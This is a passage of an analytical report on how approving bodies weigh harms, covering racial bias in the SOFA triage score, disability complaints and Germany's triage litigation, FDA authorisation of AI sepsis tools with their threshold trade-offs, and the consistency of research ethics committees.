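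SOFA did only moderately well at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. When one patient from each group was compared, the one who died had the higher score about 68 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports figures of 73 to 79 per cent for most ethnic groups in two other large databases. The score also predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation, Ashana and colleagues found that this error wrongly kept 9.4 per cent of all Black patients out of the highest priority group.

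*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in 95,549 intensive-care patients, some of whom had several stays. With New York's thresholds, and a score of 7 counted in the top group, the following shares of stays ended in death.

| SOFA score | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
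| 8 to 11 | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The score clearly separates the three groups, though about half of the patients in the lowest group survived. The gaps between Black and white patients look small, but they grow when patients in the same hospital are compared. In that comparison, the odds of death in the top group were 30 per cent lower for Black patients than for white patients. Miller and colleagues calculated that in a severe shortage, New York's cut-off would wrongly deny top priority in 9 per cent of Black patients' stays.

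Part of the cause is probably creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients with equally healthy kidneys, so they get points for kidney failure they do not have. Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out reduced the racial error. Overestimating Black patients' risk of death disadvantages them much as assigning them a lower weight would.

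Studies disagree on whether priority under these rules varies by race. Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, found no significant link between race and priority in 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, found a strong link in 498 patients whom doctors had scored during a real surge. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as everyone else to be in the lowest priority group. Miller and colleagues argue that comparing priorities is not enough. In their data the median score was 4 for both races, and the unfairness appeared only when they checked who had survived. An approving body that compared only the racial makeup of the priority groups could easily have passed this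 rule as fair.

### The disability complaints of 2020

In the spring of 2020, without waiting for a shortage, American disability groups began filing complaints with the civil rights office of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can act against states that receive HHS money. One complaint concerned criteria that Alabama had written in 2010. HHS (2020) feared that these would let hospitals deny or stop ventilation "simply because an individual has an intellectual disability", and that a strict age limit might exclude older people without any examination.

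Alabama had issued new guidelines that February, but the old criteria were still on some state web pages, and it was unclear whether parts of them still applied. According to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*, the state took down the links, announced that the 2010 document was not in effect and promised not to write or interpret its guidelines that way in future.

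Pennsylvania followed within days, revising its guidelines. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Reverses Guidance on Disability Care During Covid-19* (2020) reported that the earlier version had listed particular impairments that lowered a patient's priority. By August, when Utah changed its guidelines, the office had settled seven discrimination cases arising from the pandemic (HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020)). No state had needed the office's permission for its rule, but the complaints arrived early enough for the office to work rather like an approving body. It could object to discrimination but had no say in how accurate the scores were.

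New York's guidelines also drew a complaint, from Disability Rights New York on 7 April 2020. The NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, wrote to the federal office about it nine days later. Under the guidelines, people who live permanently on a ventilator keep it as long as they stay out of acute hospitals, because the task force thought it unacceptable to take ventilators from stable patients who would probably die without them. If they come to a hospital for treatment, they enter the protocol like anyone else. This treats everyone in the hospital equally, but it gives a disabled person with pneumonia a reason to stay at home.

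White and Lo revised their protocol in April 2020 after critics argued that it broke anti-discrimination law. Wunsch and colleagues tested the original because the new version was difficult to turn into a calculation. They noted that guidelines based on the new version, such as Colorado's, had returned to lists of diagnoses to make it usable. The federal office wanted doctors to assess each patient individually. A rule that leaves more to individual judgment is less likely to exclude a whole group, but it is also harder to program, test or audit.

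### Germany's court orders a law

Germany entered the pandemic with no law on triage. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI (the association for intensive and emergency medicine) and seven other professional societies. The recommendations ranked patients by their prospects of successful treatment. Nine people, most of them with disabilities that put them at high risk from covid-19, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. They feared that doctors would read their impairments as signs of frailty or additional illness and rate their chances lower. They also argued that only parliament could settle the criteria, because the people affected could exert influence only there.

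In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (16 December 2021), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the complaint of eight disabled people. It based its decision on the constitution's ban on disadvantaging anyone because of disability. The state normally has wide freedom in how it protects people from discrimination by others. Because lives were at risk in this case, the Court found that parliament had a specific duty to act and had violated it by doing nothing. The Court left parliament to choose the means, as long as they gave disabled people effective protection, and did not prescribe a rule itself.

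The order did not strictly require a complete triage code. Dederer (2021) argued in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage* that the order would still lead to one, because a ban on disability discrimination makes sense only within a general law on how to choose between patients.

The federal parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect on 14 December 2022. When an infectious disease caused a shortage of intensive care, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival. This criterion is close to New York's definition of survival. Unlike New York, Germany forbade doctors to take treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

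Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) argued that this ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant. The New York simulation partly supports this, because about 94 per cent of the rationing there consisted of removing ventilators. Under the German rule, those patients would have kept their ventilators, and the main criterion would have mattered only when several people were waiting for a newly free bed. Whether the ban would cause more deaths depends on how well doctors can choose which patients to take off ventilators. With New York's original rule, the ban might have saved lives.

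### The wrong parliament

Doctors challenged the new section with the support of their union, the Marburger Bund. Two of the complainants were emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). They relied on the freedom to practise their profession, which Article 12 of the constitution protects.

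The Court decided in their favour on 23 September 2025, by six votes to two (experten's *Verfassungsgericht erklärt § 5c IfSG für nichtig*), and published the decision on 4 November. The operative sentence, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares section 5c incompatible with Article 12 and void. A law may restrict how doctors work, as the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) explains, but it has to come from a legislature with power over the subject. Section 5c failed that requirement, so the ruling does not mean that doctors' freedom outweighs the protection of disabled patients.

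In Germany the states hold every legislative power that the constitution does not give to the federation. The federation may pass laws against communicable diseases, but the Court held that this power does not cover rules for allocating intensive-care beds, because they deal with the consequences of an epidemic rather than the spread of infection. The Court therefore did not rule on whether short-term survival was the right criterion or whether the ban on removing treatment was sound.

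The duty to protect disabled people remains, and it now falls to sixteen state parliaments. Two days after publication, federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen's *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025)). The German Disability Council feared that protection would depend on where a person lives. The city of Bremen, for example, is surrounded by another state, so an ambulance could take a patient from one triage law to another in a few minutes.

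Berlin's position shows how unclear the responsibility for triage law was. In January 2022 a member of the state parliament asked when the government would propose a triage law, and it replied that only the federation could do so. The same member asked again after the 2025 decision (Senat von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025)). The state had some excuse, since the Court had referred in 2021 to "the legislator" without saying which one. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the Court had first found that the federal parliament had failed in its duty and then, four years later, ruled that it was not the responsible legislator.

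### Parliament or the profession

Many doctors would prefer that parliaments not set triage rules. An editorial from the medical chamber of Hesse, Landesärztekammer Hessen (2025), welcomed the ruling, arguing that a law can never regulate triage because each case needs a medical judgment guided by ethics and humanity. The New York task force had a more practical worry, that a statute would be out of date before anyone could amend it. The simulation of its own protocol supports this, since a timetable designed for influenza seems to have worked poorly for patients with covid-19.

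Triage still follows a rule when it is left to the profession. German doctors already had one in 2020, written by their own medical societies, and the people who stood to lose most from it had no vote on it. Without a statute, doctors are also less certain what the criminal law allows. A hospital that ranks patients by computer has to set the criteria in advance rather than case by case. The European Union has its own requirements for emergency triage software, but they do not specify which parliament may choose those criteria for a German hospital.

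A state parliament could forbid doctors to consider disability or remaining years of life and decide whether they may remove a ventilator, while leaving a medical body to choose and revise the method of predicting survival. The medical body could then correct a score like SOFA as soon as the records showed an error.

Some disabilities lower a person's chance of surviving pneumonia, so the division is not entirely clear. Including these disabilities in a score will rank some disabled patients lower, but omitting them will make the score less accurate. The complainants of 2021 had objected to this use of their impairments, and section 5c's survival test would not necessarily have ended it.

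## The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medical AI

A test on old patient records could have exposed the failure of New York's triage rule years before the pandemic, but no public body had to run one. Medical software sold in the United States faces stricter rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, can require such a test before a product goes on sale. Its reviewers are well equipped to check whether a program's predictions are accurate. They pay much less attention to how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, although that choice also affects which patients are harmed.

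### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk, and the class largely determines what a company has to prove. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes:

- A 510(k) notification, named after a section of the statute, is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, its technology and its tested performance.
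- A De Novo request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no equivalent on the market. The company shows that general rules and some special conditions are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later products can use the first one as their 510(k) comparison.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The company has to produce clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

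The FDA has cleared most AI devices through the 510(k) route, which is quicker than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch. However, a weakness the FDA accepts in the first product of a kind can become the standard for the next.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* notes that none of the devices used generative AI. A July 2026 study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that growth was concentrated in specialties that rely on images. The FDA therefore has far more experience with software that reads scans than with software that predicts which patients are in danger.

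Many of these products reached the market with little public evidence from patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined all 521 authorisations on the FDA's 2022 list, which went back to 1995, and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 per cent. Only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals choosing a product could not see it.

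### A sepsis score with two thresholds

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Early antibiotics help, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise in time. In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request from the Chicago company Prenosis for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool it had authorised for recognising sepsis. The software takes up to 22 measurements from a patient's record, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and produces a score from 0 to 100. It is for adults whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture.

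The score sorts patients into four bands. Sepsis is "unlikely" below 12.2, "possible" from 12.2, "likely" from 30.6 and "very likely" from 87.2. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, covers 698 patients with a usable result, 151 of whom had sepsis. Of those 151, seven were in the "unlikely" band and 20 in the "possible" band.

These counts show what would happen to 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, if a hospital acted on every score above one threshold or the other.

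| Threshold for an alarm | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | 48 | 2 | 559 |
| 30.6 | 41 | 9 | 321 |

The lower threshold catches between six and seven more people with sepsis, at the price of 238 more false alarms. A false alarm can lead to antibiotics that the patient does not need, or delay the search for what is really wrong. If one missed case counts as *w* false alarms, the two thresholds do equal harm when

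*w* = 238 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 36

A hospital should use 12.2 if it considers a missed case more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm, and 30.6 if it considers it less than 36 times as bad. This *w* is a weight, like the points for urgency in the lung score, except that nobody has to write it down.

The balance between extra cases caught and false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients tested. In the company's study, 22 per cent had sepsis, and at that rate each extra case caught comes with only about seven false alarms. If a hospital ordered blood cultures more freely, a smaller share of the patients it tested would have sepsis, and the same threshold would produce more false alarms for each extra case caught.

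### How the company chose the numbers

Prenosis set the lower threshold to catch as many cases as possible while limiting false alarms to half of the patients without sepsis. It chose one half because about that share of these patients already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. This limit reflects the amount of over-treatment that doctors already tolerated, but does not show that they are right to tolerate it. In the study, the false-alarm rate was higher than planned, at 59 per cent.

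In setting the threshold of 30.6, the company tried to do well on both sensitivity, the share of septic patients who get an alarm, and specificity, the share of other patients who do not. If this means maximizing the sum of the two, a common convention, it implies an answer to the moral question of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. With 50 septic patients and 950 others, one missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/50 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950, so maximizing the sum means treating a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With the share of sepsis in the company's study, a missed case would count as 3.6 times as bad.

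### What the FDA examined

The FDA closely examined the evidence for Prenosis's sepsis software. The company had first planned to test it partly on patients from hospitals that had supplied its training data. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that the FDA had the company separate those patients from a group at hospitals that had supplied none. The FDA also prefers doctors from outside the patients' hospitals to decide which patients had sepsis. Prenosis had used doctors from the same hospitals, so it had outside doctors recheck 70 cases, and they agreed with the original decision on 68.

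None of the main tests for success depended on the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. One required a randomly chosen patient with sepsis to score higher than one without it at least 75 per cent of the time. The result was 81 per cent, which would have been the same whatever thresholds the company had picked. Another required sepsis to become more common from each band to the next, which a wide range of thresholds would have satisfied.

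FDA reviewers were concerned about the seven septic patients in the lowest band, because a doctor who read "sepsis unlikely" might delay treatment. A further analysis found that none of the seven had died in hospital, compared with 12.8 per cent of all the patients with sepsis. The FDA took this as a sign that the software tended to miss milder cases.

That offers little reassurance, because if the seven had been exactly as ill as the rest, there would still have been a 38 per cent chance that all of them survived (0.872⁷). The company also calculated the scores afterwards, from stored data and blood samples, so the doctors who treated those seven people had not seen a score indicating that sepsis was unlikely.

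In its conclusion, the FDA listed harms from both missed cases and false alarms, including needless treatment and alarm fatigue among staff, and judged that the benefits outweighed them. It did not say how many false alarms a caught case was worth. The order that created the new category, FDA (2024), requires performance goals to be "clinically justified" but sets no limit on either kind of error. According to the closing part of the summary in Innolitics, the company submitted no information on patients' views. So the agency investigated the missed cases but otherwise accepted the company's choice of how to balance the two errors.

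The FDA left the choice partly to doctors, who see all four bands and decide when to treat. A doctor who knows the patient may do better than any fixed cut-off. But the company decided where the words "unlikely" and "likely" apply, and those words influence the doctor's decision.

### A second tool that missed its target

In April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from the New York company Bayesian Health through the 510(k) route, with the ImmunoScore as the comparison device. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 inputs where the ImmunoScore uses 22, and it continuously monitors every adult in the hospital, including patients nobody suspects of having sepsis. The FDA accepted that both products had the same intended use and that these differences raised no new kind of safety question.

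The company tested its software on 7,732 hospital stays. The study's target required the software to catch more than 80 per cent of sepsis cases even at the bottom of the range of statistical uncertainty. The software missed this target, catching 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4 per cent, with a range from 74.2 to 84.6, according to the summary published with the clearance (FDA, 2026). It easily met the matching target for patients without sepsis, correctly raising no alarm for 89.5 per cent of them.

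The company based its case on the "totality" of the software's performance, and the FDA cleared the software. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, the software would miss about 10 cases and raise about 99 false alarms. These figures do not show whether it is better or worse than the ImmunoScore, because a hospital's whole population probably includes many people who are easy to recognise as free of sepsis.

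The decision can reasonably be defended. Eighty per cent was a round number, and a tool that finds sepsis where nobody suspected it may be useful even if it misses a fifth of cases. But fixing a target beforehand is meant to stop a company from choosing its standard after seeing the results. If 80 per cent was too strict, someone should have said so before the study. The special conditions of 2024 set no minimum that could have settled the matter.

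### Approving updates in advance

Software changes more often than a device like a pacemaker, but companies traditionally had to make a new submission for each significant change to a device. A 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the company does not need to make a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

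Suppose a company wants to retrain a sepsis score every year on new patients. Its plan might state which data it will use, require the new version to catch at least 95 per cent of cases in a separate test set, and commit the company to keeping the old version if the new one fails. The FDA reviews this plan once, and the company then runs the tests and decides whether each new version has passed. The FDA thus delegates that decision to the company, and the check is only as good as the criteria in the plan. A version that caught 95 per cent of cases by raising the alarm for nearly every patient would pass unless the plan also limited false alarms.

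A plan that required only good ranking of patients, like the 75 per cent test for the ImmunoScore, would let the company move its thresholds anywhere. The FDA could prevent this by approving a range for the rate of each kind of error. It could also treat any change to a threshold as a new decision, since it shifts harm between patients even when the predictions stay the same.

Neither sepsis tool tests the system yet. The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore as a fixed algorithm, and the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records no authorised plan for Bayesian Health. Hospitals can also undo what the agency approved by adjusting the thresholds of the prediction software they buy. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals routinely make such adjustments, and that shifting the threshold changed the result for up to 49 per cent of patients in one large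 set of diabetes records.

### Performance after approval

Hospitals were using sepsis software long before the FDA authorised any, MedTech Dive reported in 2024. The best-known example came from Epic, which supplies record systems to many American hospitals. Its sepsis model had done well in internal tests. But when outside researchers tried it on 38,455 hospital stays in 2021, it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised alarms on 18 per cent of all stays, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. Epic has since revised the model. The episode is a good argument for the FDA's insistence on testing at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

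Some evidence suggests that a good alarm saves lives. A 2022 study of the system behind Bayesian Health's product covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Patients with sepsis were 18 per cent less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alarm, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But the study did not assign patients at random, and clinicians who respond quickly to an alarm may also give better care in other ways.

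Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a faulty product, are the most direct evidence of how reliable the FDA's decisions are. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing beforehand would have caught some of the faults. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

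The true failure rate may be higher or lower than the recall rate. Many of the devices were new and had little time to fail, but a recall may mean only that the company sent out a small software correction. Recalls also cannot reveal a badly chosen alarm threshold, because software that raises the alarm at the score its makers intended has no fault to report, however many patients it misses.

Prenosis has to monitor the ImmunoScore for as long as hospitals use it. It will analyse results every year or whenever it has 750 new scores, check whether sepsis still becomes more common from one score band to the next, and switch the software off if the incoming data have drifted too far. Its own managers review the findings. To handle more patients, Prenosis will use a computer to identify which of them had sepsis, although this method tends to overcount cases. Congress has asked the FDA whether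 it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after they go on sale, and in 2025 the agency invited ideas on how to measure their performance (Congressional Research Service).

### Two kinds of error

The FDA also has a threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before approving a product. Requiring more makes the agency less likely to approve a product that harms people, but more likely to delay or refuse one that would have saved lives.

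Let *p* be the probability that a product works, *B* the lives it would save each year if it does, and *H* the lives it would cost if it does not. Approving it now does more good than waiting a year for better evidence if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Suppose a product would save 200 lives if it works and lose 50 if it doesn't. Approving it would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if the probability that it works is above 20 per cent (50 ÷ 250). An agency that insisted on 95 per cent certainty would let many people die while it waited. This calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. Once a product is on sale, companies have less reason to run the trial that would settle whether it works, and doctors let down by one product may distrust the next.

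Officials feel the error of approving a harmful product more than the error of delaying a useful one. Victims of a harmful drug can be identified, hire lawyers and sometimes get a hearing in Congress, while people who die during a delay seldom know that an unapproved product could have helped. The agency's most celebrated decision was its refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s. Its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence on the drug, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. A large public movement against delay emerged only with the AIDS epidemic, when patients protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988.

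Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one for a range of illnesses. The agency conventionally accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug passes a trial. They calculated that it should accept around 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and that it should be stricter than it is for some milder diseases. The calculation depends on how much worse it is to die of the disease than to suffer from a bad drug, so the FDA's standard of evidence also includes a judgment about how to weigh those harms.

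The harm caused by delays in authorizing sepsis software is hard to estimate. The law gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request, but the agency took 333 days to decide the one for the ImmunoScore. Bayesian Health waited 420 days for its clearance. Hospitals had already used an earlier version of its system for years, however, so the delay did not keep the alarm from every patient who might have benefited.

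### Advisory committees and their votes

For difficult decisions, mostly about drugs, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. The members are mainly doctors, scientists and statisticians, often with a consumer or patient representative. They read the company's evidence and the agency's analysis, question both sides in public, and usually vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

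Two studies seem to disagree on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees when it departs from their advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the agency departed from its committees' advice 22 per cent of the time, and that in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), which covered only drugs, found that the FDA approved 97 per cent of new drugs after a vote in favour and a third after a vote against.

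Part of the difference probably arises because the 2023 study followed drugs for longer, so a drug that the FDA first rejected and later approved could count as agreement with a favourable vote. Together, the studies suggest that the FDA often asks for more evidence than its advisers want but seldom permanently rejects a drug they support. The studies cannot show who was right, because a committee gives its view on one day and the company may later return with a better trial.

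### Aducanumab

The most disputed departure from a committee's advice concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It later analysed more data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, while high-dose patients in the other trial had not benefited.

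In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on grounds that it had not put to the committee. Aducanumab clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA decided that this was "reasonably likely" to help patients. That was enough under a procedure called accelerated approval, provided that Biogen ran another trial to confirm the benefit.

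Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the 2023 study of committee votes. Roughly four in ten patients on the high dose had shown swelling or bleeding on brain scans. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, before the confirmatory trial had finished.

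In 2022, an investigation by two committees of the House of Representatives found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. This looks like cultural capture, but patient groups had also campaigned for approval, and some officials clearly thought that people with a fatal disease should be free to take the risk. The idea about amyloid was also at least plausible. Two later drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in their trials, and the FDA approved both.

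The agency's error is easier to identify in its procedure. It changed the question after the experts had answered it, so nobody outside the agency could examine the new grounds before patients began taking the drug. The lung board similarly invited comments only after its new weight had taken effect.

### Fees, jobs and financial ties

Companies have paid the FDA to review drugs since 1992 and devices since 2002, and these fees now supply nearly half of its budget. A company pays whether or not the FDA authorizes its product. The industry influences the agency more indirectly, by negotiating review deadlines with it every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

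Deadlines may affect the quality of FDA reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main finding. The finding suggests haste more than favouritism.

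Reviewers often go on to work for the industry. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the agency, and found that 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. A reviewer who hopes for such a job might be lenient, or might equally be thorough to impress future employers. The study did not compare the decisions of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed.

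The evidence on committee members is better because their votes are public. Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed votes on drugs from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. This supports a ban on exclusive ties but weakens the case for excluding every expert who has worked with industry.

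None of this amounts to strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the agency. Companies gain from faster reviews and close contact with officials, but the FDA also asks for evidence that they and its own advisers would rather do without. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the FDA's regime for AI devices "strong" on accountability and "adequate" on legitimacy, citing its public summaries, reports of harm and power to withdraw products, though these are one analyst's ratings. Publication still matters, because anyone can work out the sepsis trade-off from the FDA's tables, whereas Germany's rules let a carmaker keep its collision rule private.

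### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the FDA dismissed recently hired employees, including specialists in AI devices, and then asked some to come back. That spring the federal health department cut about 3,500 more jobs at the agency. The department said reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs, but reviewers rely on the people who run their meetings, computers and libraries. For AI, the loss of a few specialists matters more than the total number of cuts, because they are hard to replace when companies can pay them far more.

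The FDA also changed its use of outside advice. In April 2025 it said it would, where the law allowed, stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates to advisory committees. This probably has little effect on decisions, since industry representatives had no vote. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said the FDA wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. Committees take time to assemble, and the agency had begun to publish more of its rejection letters. But a letter published after a decision cannot change it, and a public vote lets outsiders see when officials overrule their experts. The agency still sought advice on generative AI, holding two meetings of its Digital Health Advisory Committee.

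The FDA has narrowed what it reviews. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis of the advice for themselves. In 2022 guidance, the agency said that software giving a risk score or the probability of a condition should count as a device. It has since loosened its guidance on both decision-support and wellness software, which the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory". The agency had also considered exempting several types of AI radiology devices from the 510(k) requirement.

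Exemptions spare harmless products a long wait and let a smaller staff concentrate on dangerous ones. But whether software is exempt depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The same 2016 law exempts programs for hospital administration. If a program ranks patients for the last intensive-care bed, its maker could describe it as a diagnostic aid, as advice to doctors or as a tool for managing beds, and only the first description would clearly bring it before the FDA.

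## Research ethics committees

A company that wants to test a sepsis alarm on hospital patients may need permission from a research ethics committee long before it has anything to submit to the FDA. These committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide whether a study may expose people to risk. The country has about 2,300 of them, and researchers have often had to submit the same study to many. Comparing the boards' decisions directly tests whether approving bodies treat similar cases the same way. The FDA's decisions about products can't be tested this way because no other US agency makes them.

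### From Tuskegee to the review board

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama, which enrolled hundreds of Black men. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with the disease until a press report exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with a law in 1974, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The law required any institution that applied for federal health money for research on people to have a board review the risks.

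According to the historian Laura Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health was sending risky studies to a group of colleagues for review in the 1950s. Britain set up the present form of its National Health Service research ethics committees in 1991. The Health Research Authority, which coordinates these committees, says they follow the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles that the World Medical Association first published in 1964.

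### Members, votes and reasonable risk

An American board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody from outside the institution. Members may not judge a project in which they have a conflict of interest. At a full meeting, more than half the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a study passes if most of those present vote for it. English committees have up to 18 volunteers, at least a third of them lay people. They try to reach a consensus and vote only if they cannot. In spring 2024 the Health Research Authority (HRA) counted 883 members, just under half of them experts, on 64 committees.

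Before approving a study, an American board must establish that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The board also checks consent and privacy.

The regulation provides no scale for measuring what is "reasonable". Suppose a trial would probably kill one of its 1,000 participants, and its result might save 50 other patients a year. The board has to decide how much weight to give a participant's death relative to the lives of those other patients, but nobody requires it to record that weight.

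Some boards may not weigh risks against benefits at all. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* reports that Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases, but half of the reviews included no comparison of risks with benefits. Members may have made that comparison privately while reading the file, but if so, they did not test their judgments on one another.

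Under the federal regulation, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results as a risk of the research. A board reviewing a trial of triage software must protect the patients in the trial, but it should not refuse the trial because hospitals might later use the software to take ventilators away from people.

### One study at 43 veterans' sites

Green and colleagues (2006) needed approval at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system for one observational study, which tested no experimental treatment. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a shortened review, 31 required review by the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the research staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

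Forty-two of the 43 boards allowed the study, but the boards differed over procedure and paperwork. Twenty-three required sections in the consent form that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of those boards insisted on them.

A later American study met with the same variation among ethics boards, on a smaller scale. Observers went into cardiac operating rooms at five hospitals to look for threats to patient safety. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* reports that one board exempted the study, while another required a full review and spoken consent from patients and staff. Approval took from six weeks to six months.

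Abbott and Grady (2011) systematically reviewed the research on American ethics boards. Many studies had documented variation in how long boards took, how they applied the regulations and what they decided, but none had established whether the boards protected research participants.

### Britain's comparisons

An observational study that nearly every board would allow is an easy test of whether boards reach the same decision. British researchers have used harder tests.

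In 2004 and 2005, three neighbouring committees in the English Midlands reviewed the same 18 applications, mixed in with their ordinary work. Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, found that all three reached the same decision on 11. One of the other seven involved only a minor difference, because two committees wanted changes before approving and the third approved at once. In five of the remaining six, at least one committee rejected a study that another was prepared to consider further. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but with so few applications the true figure could be from about zero to 0.73.

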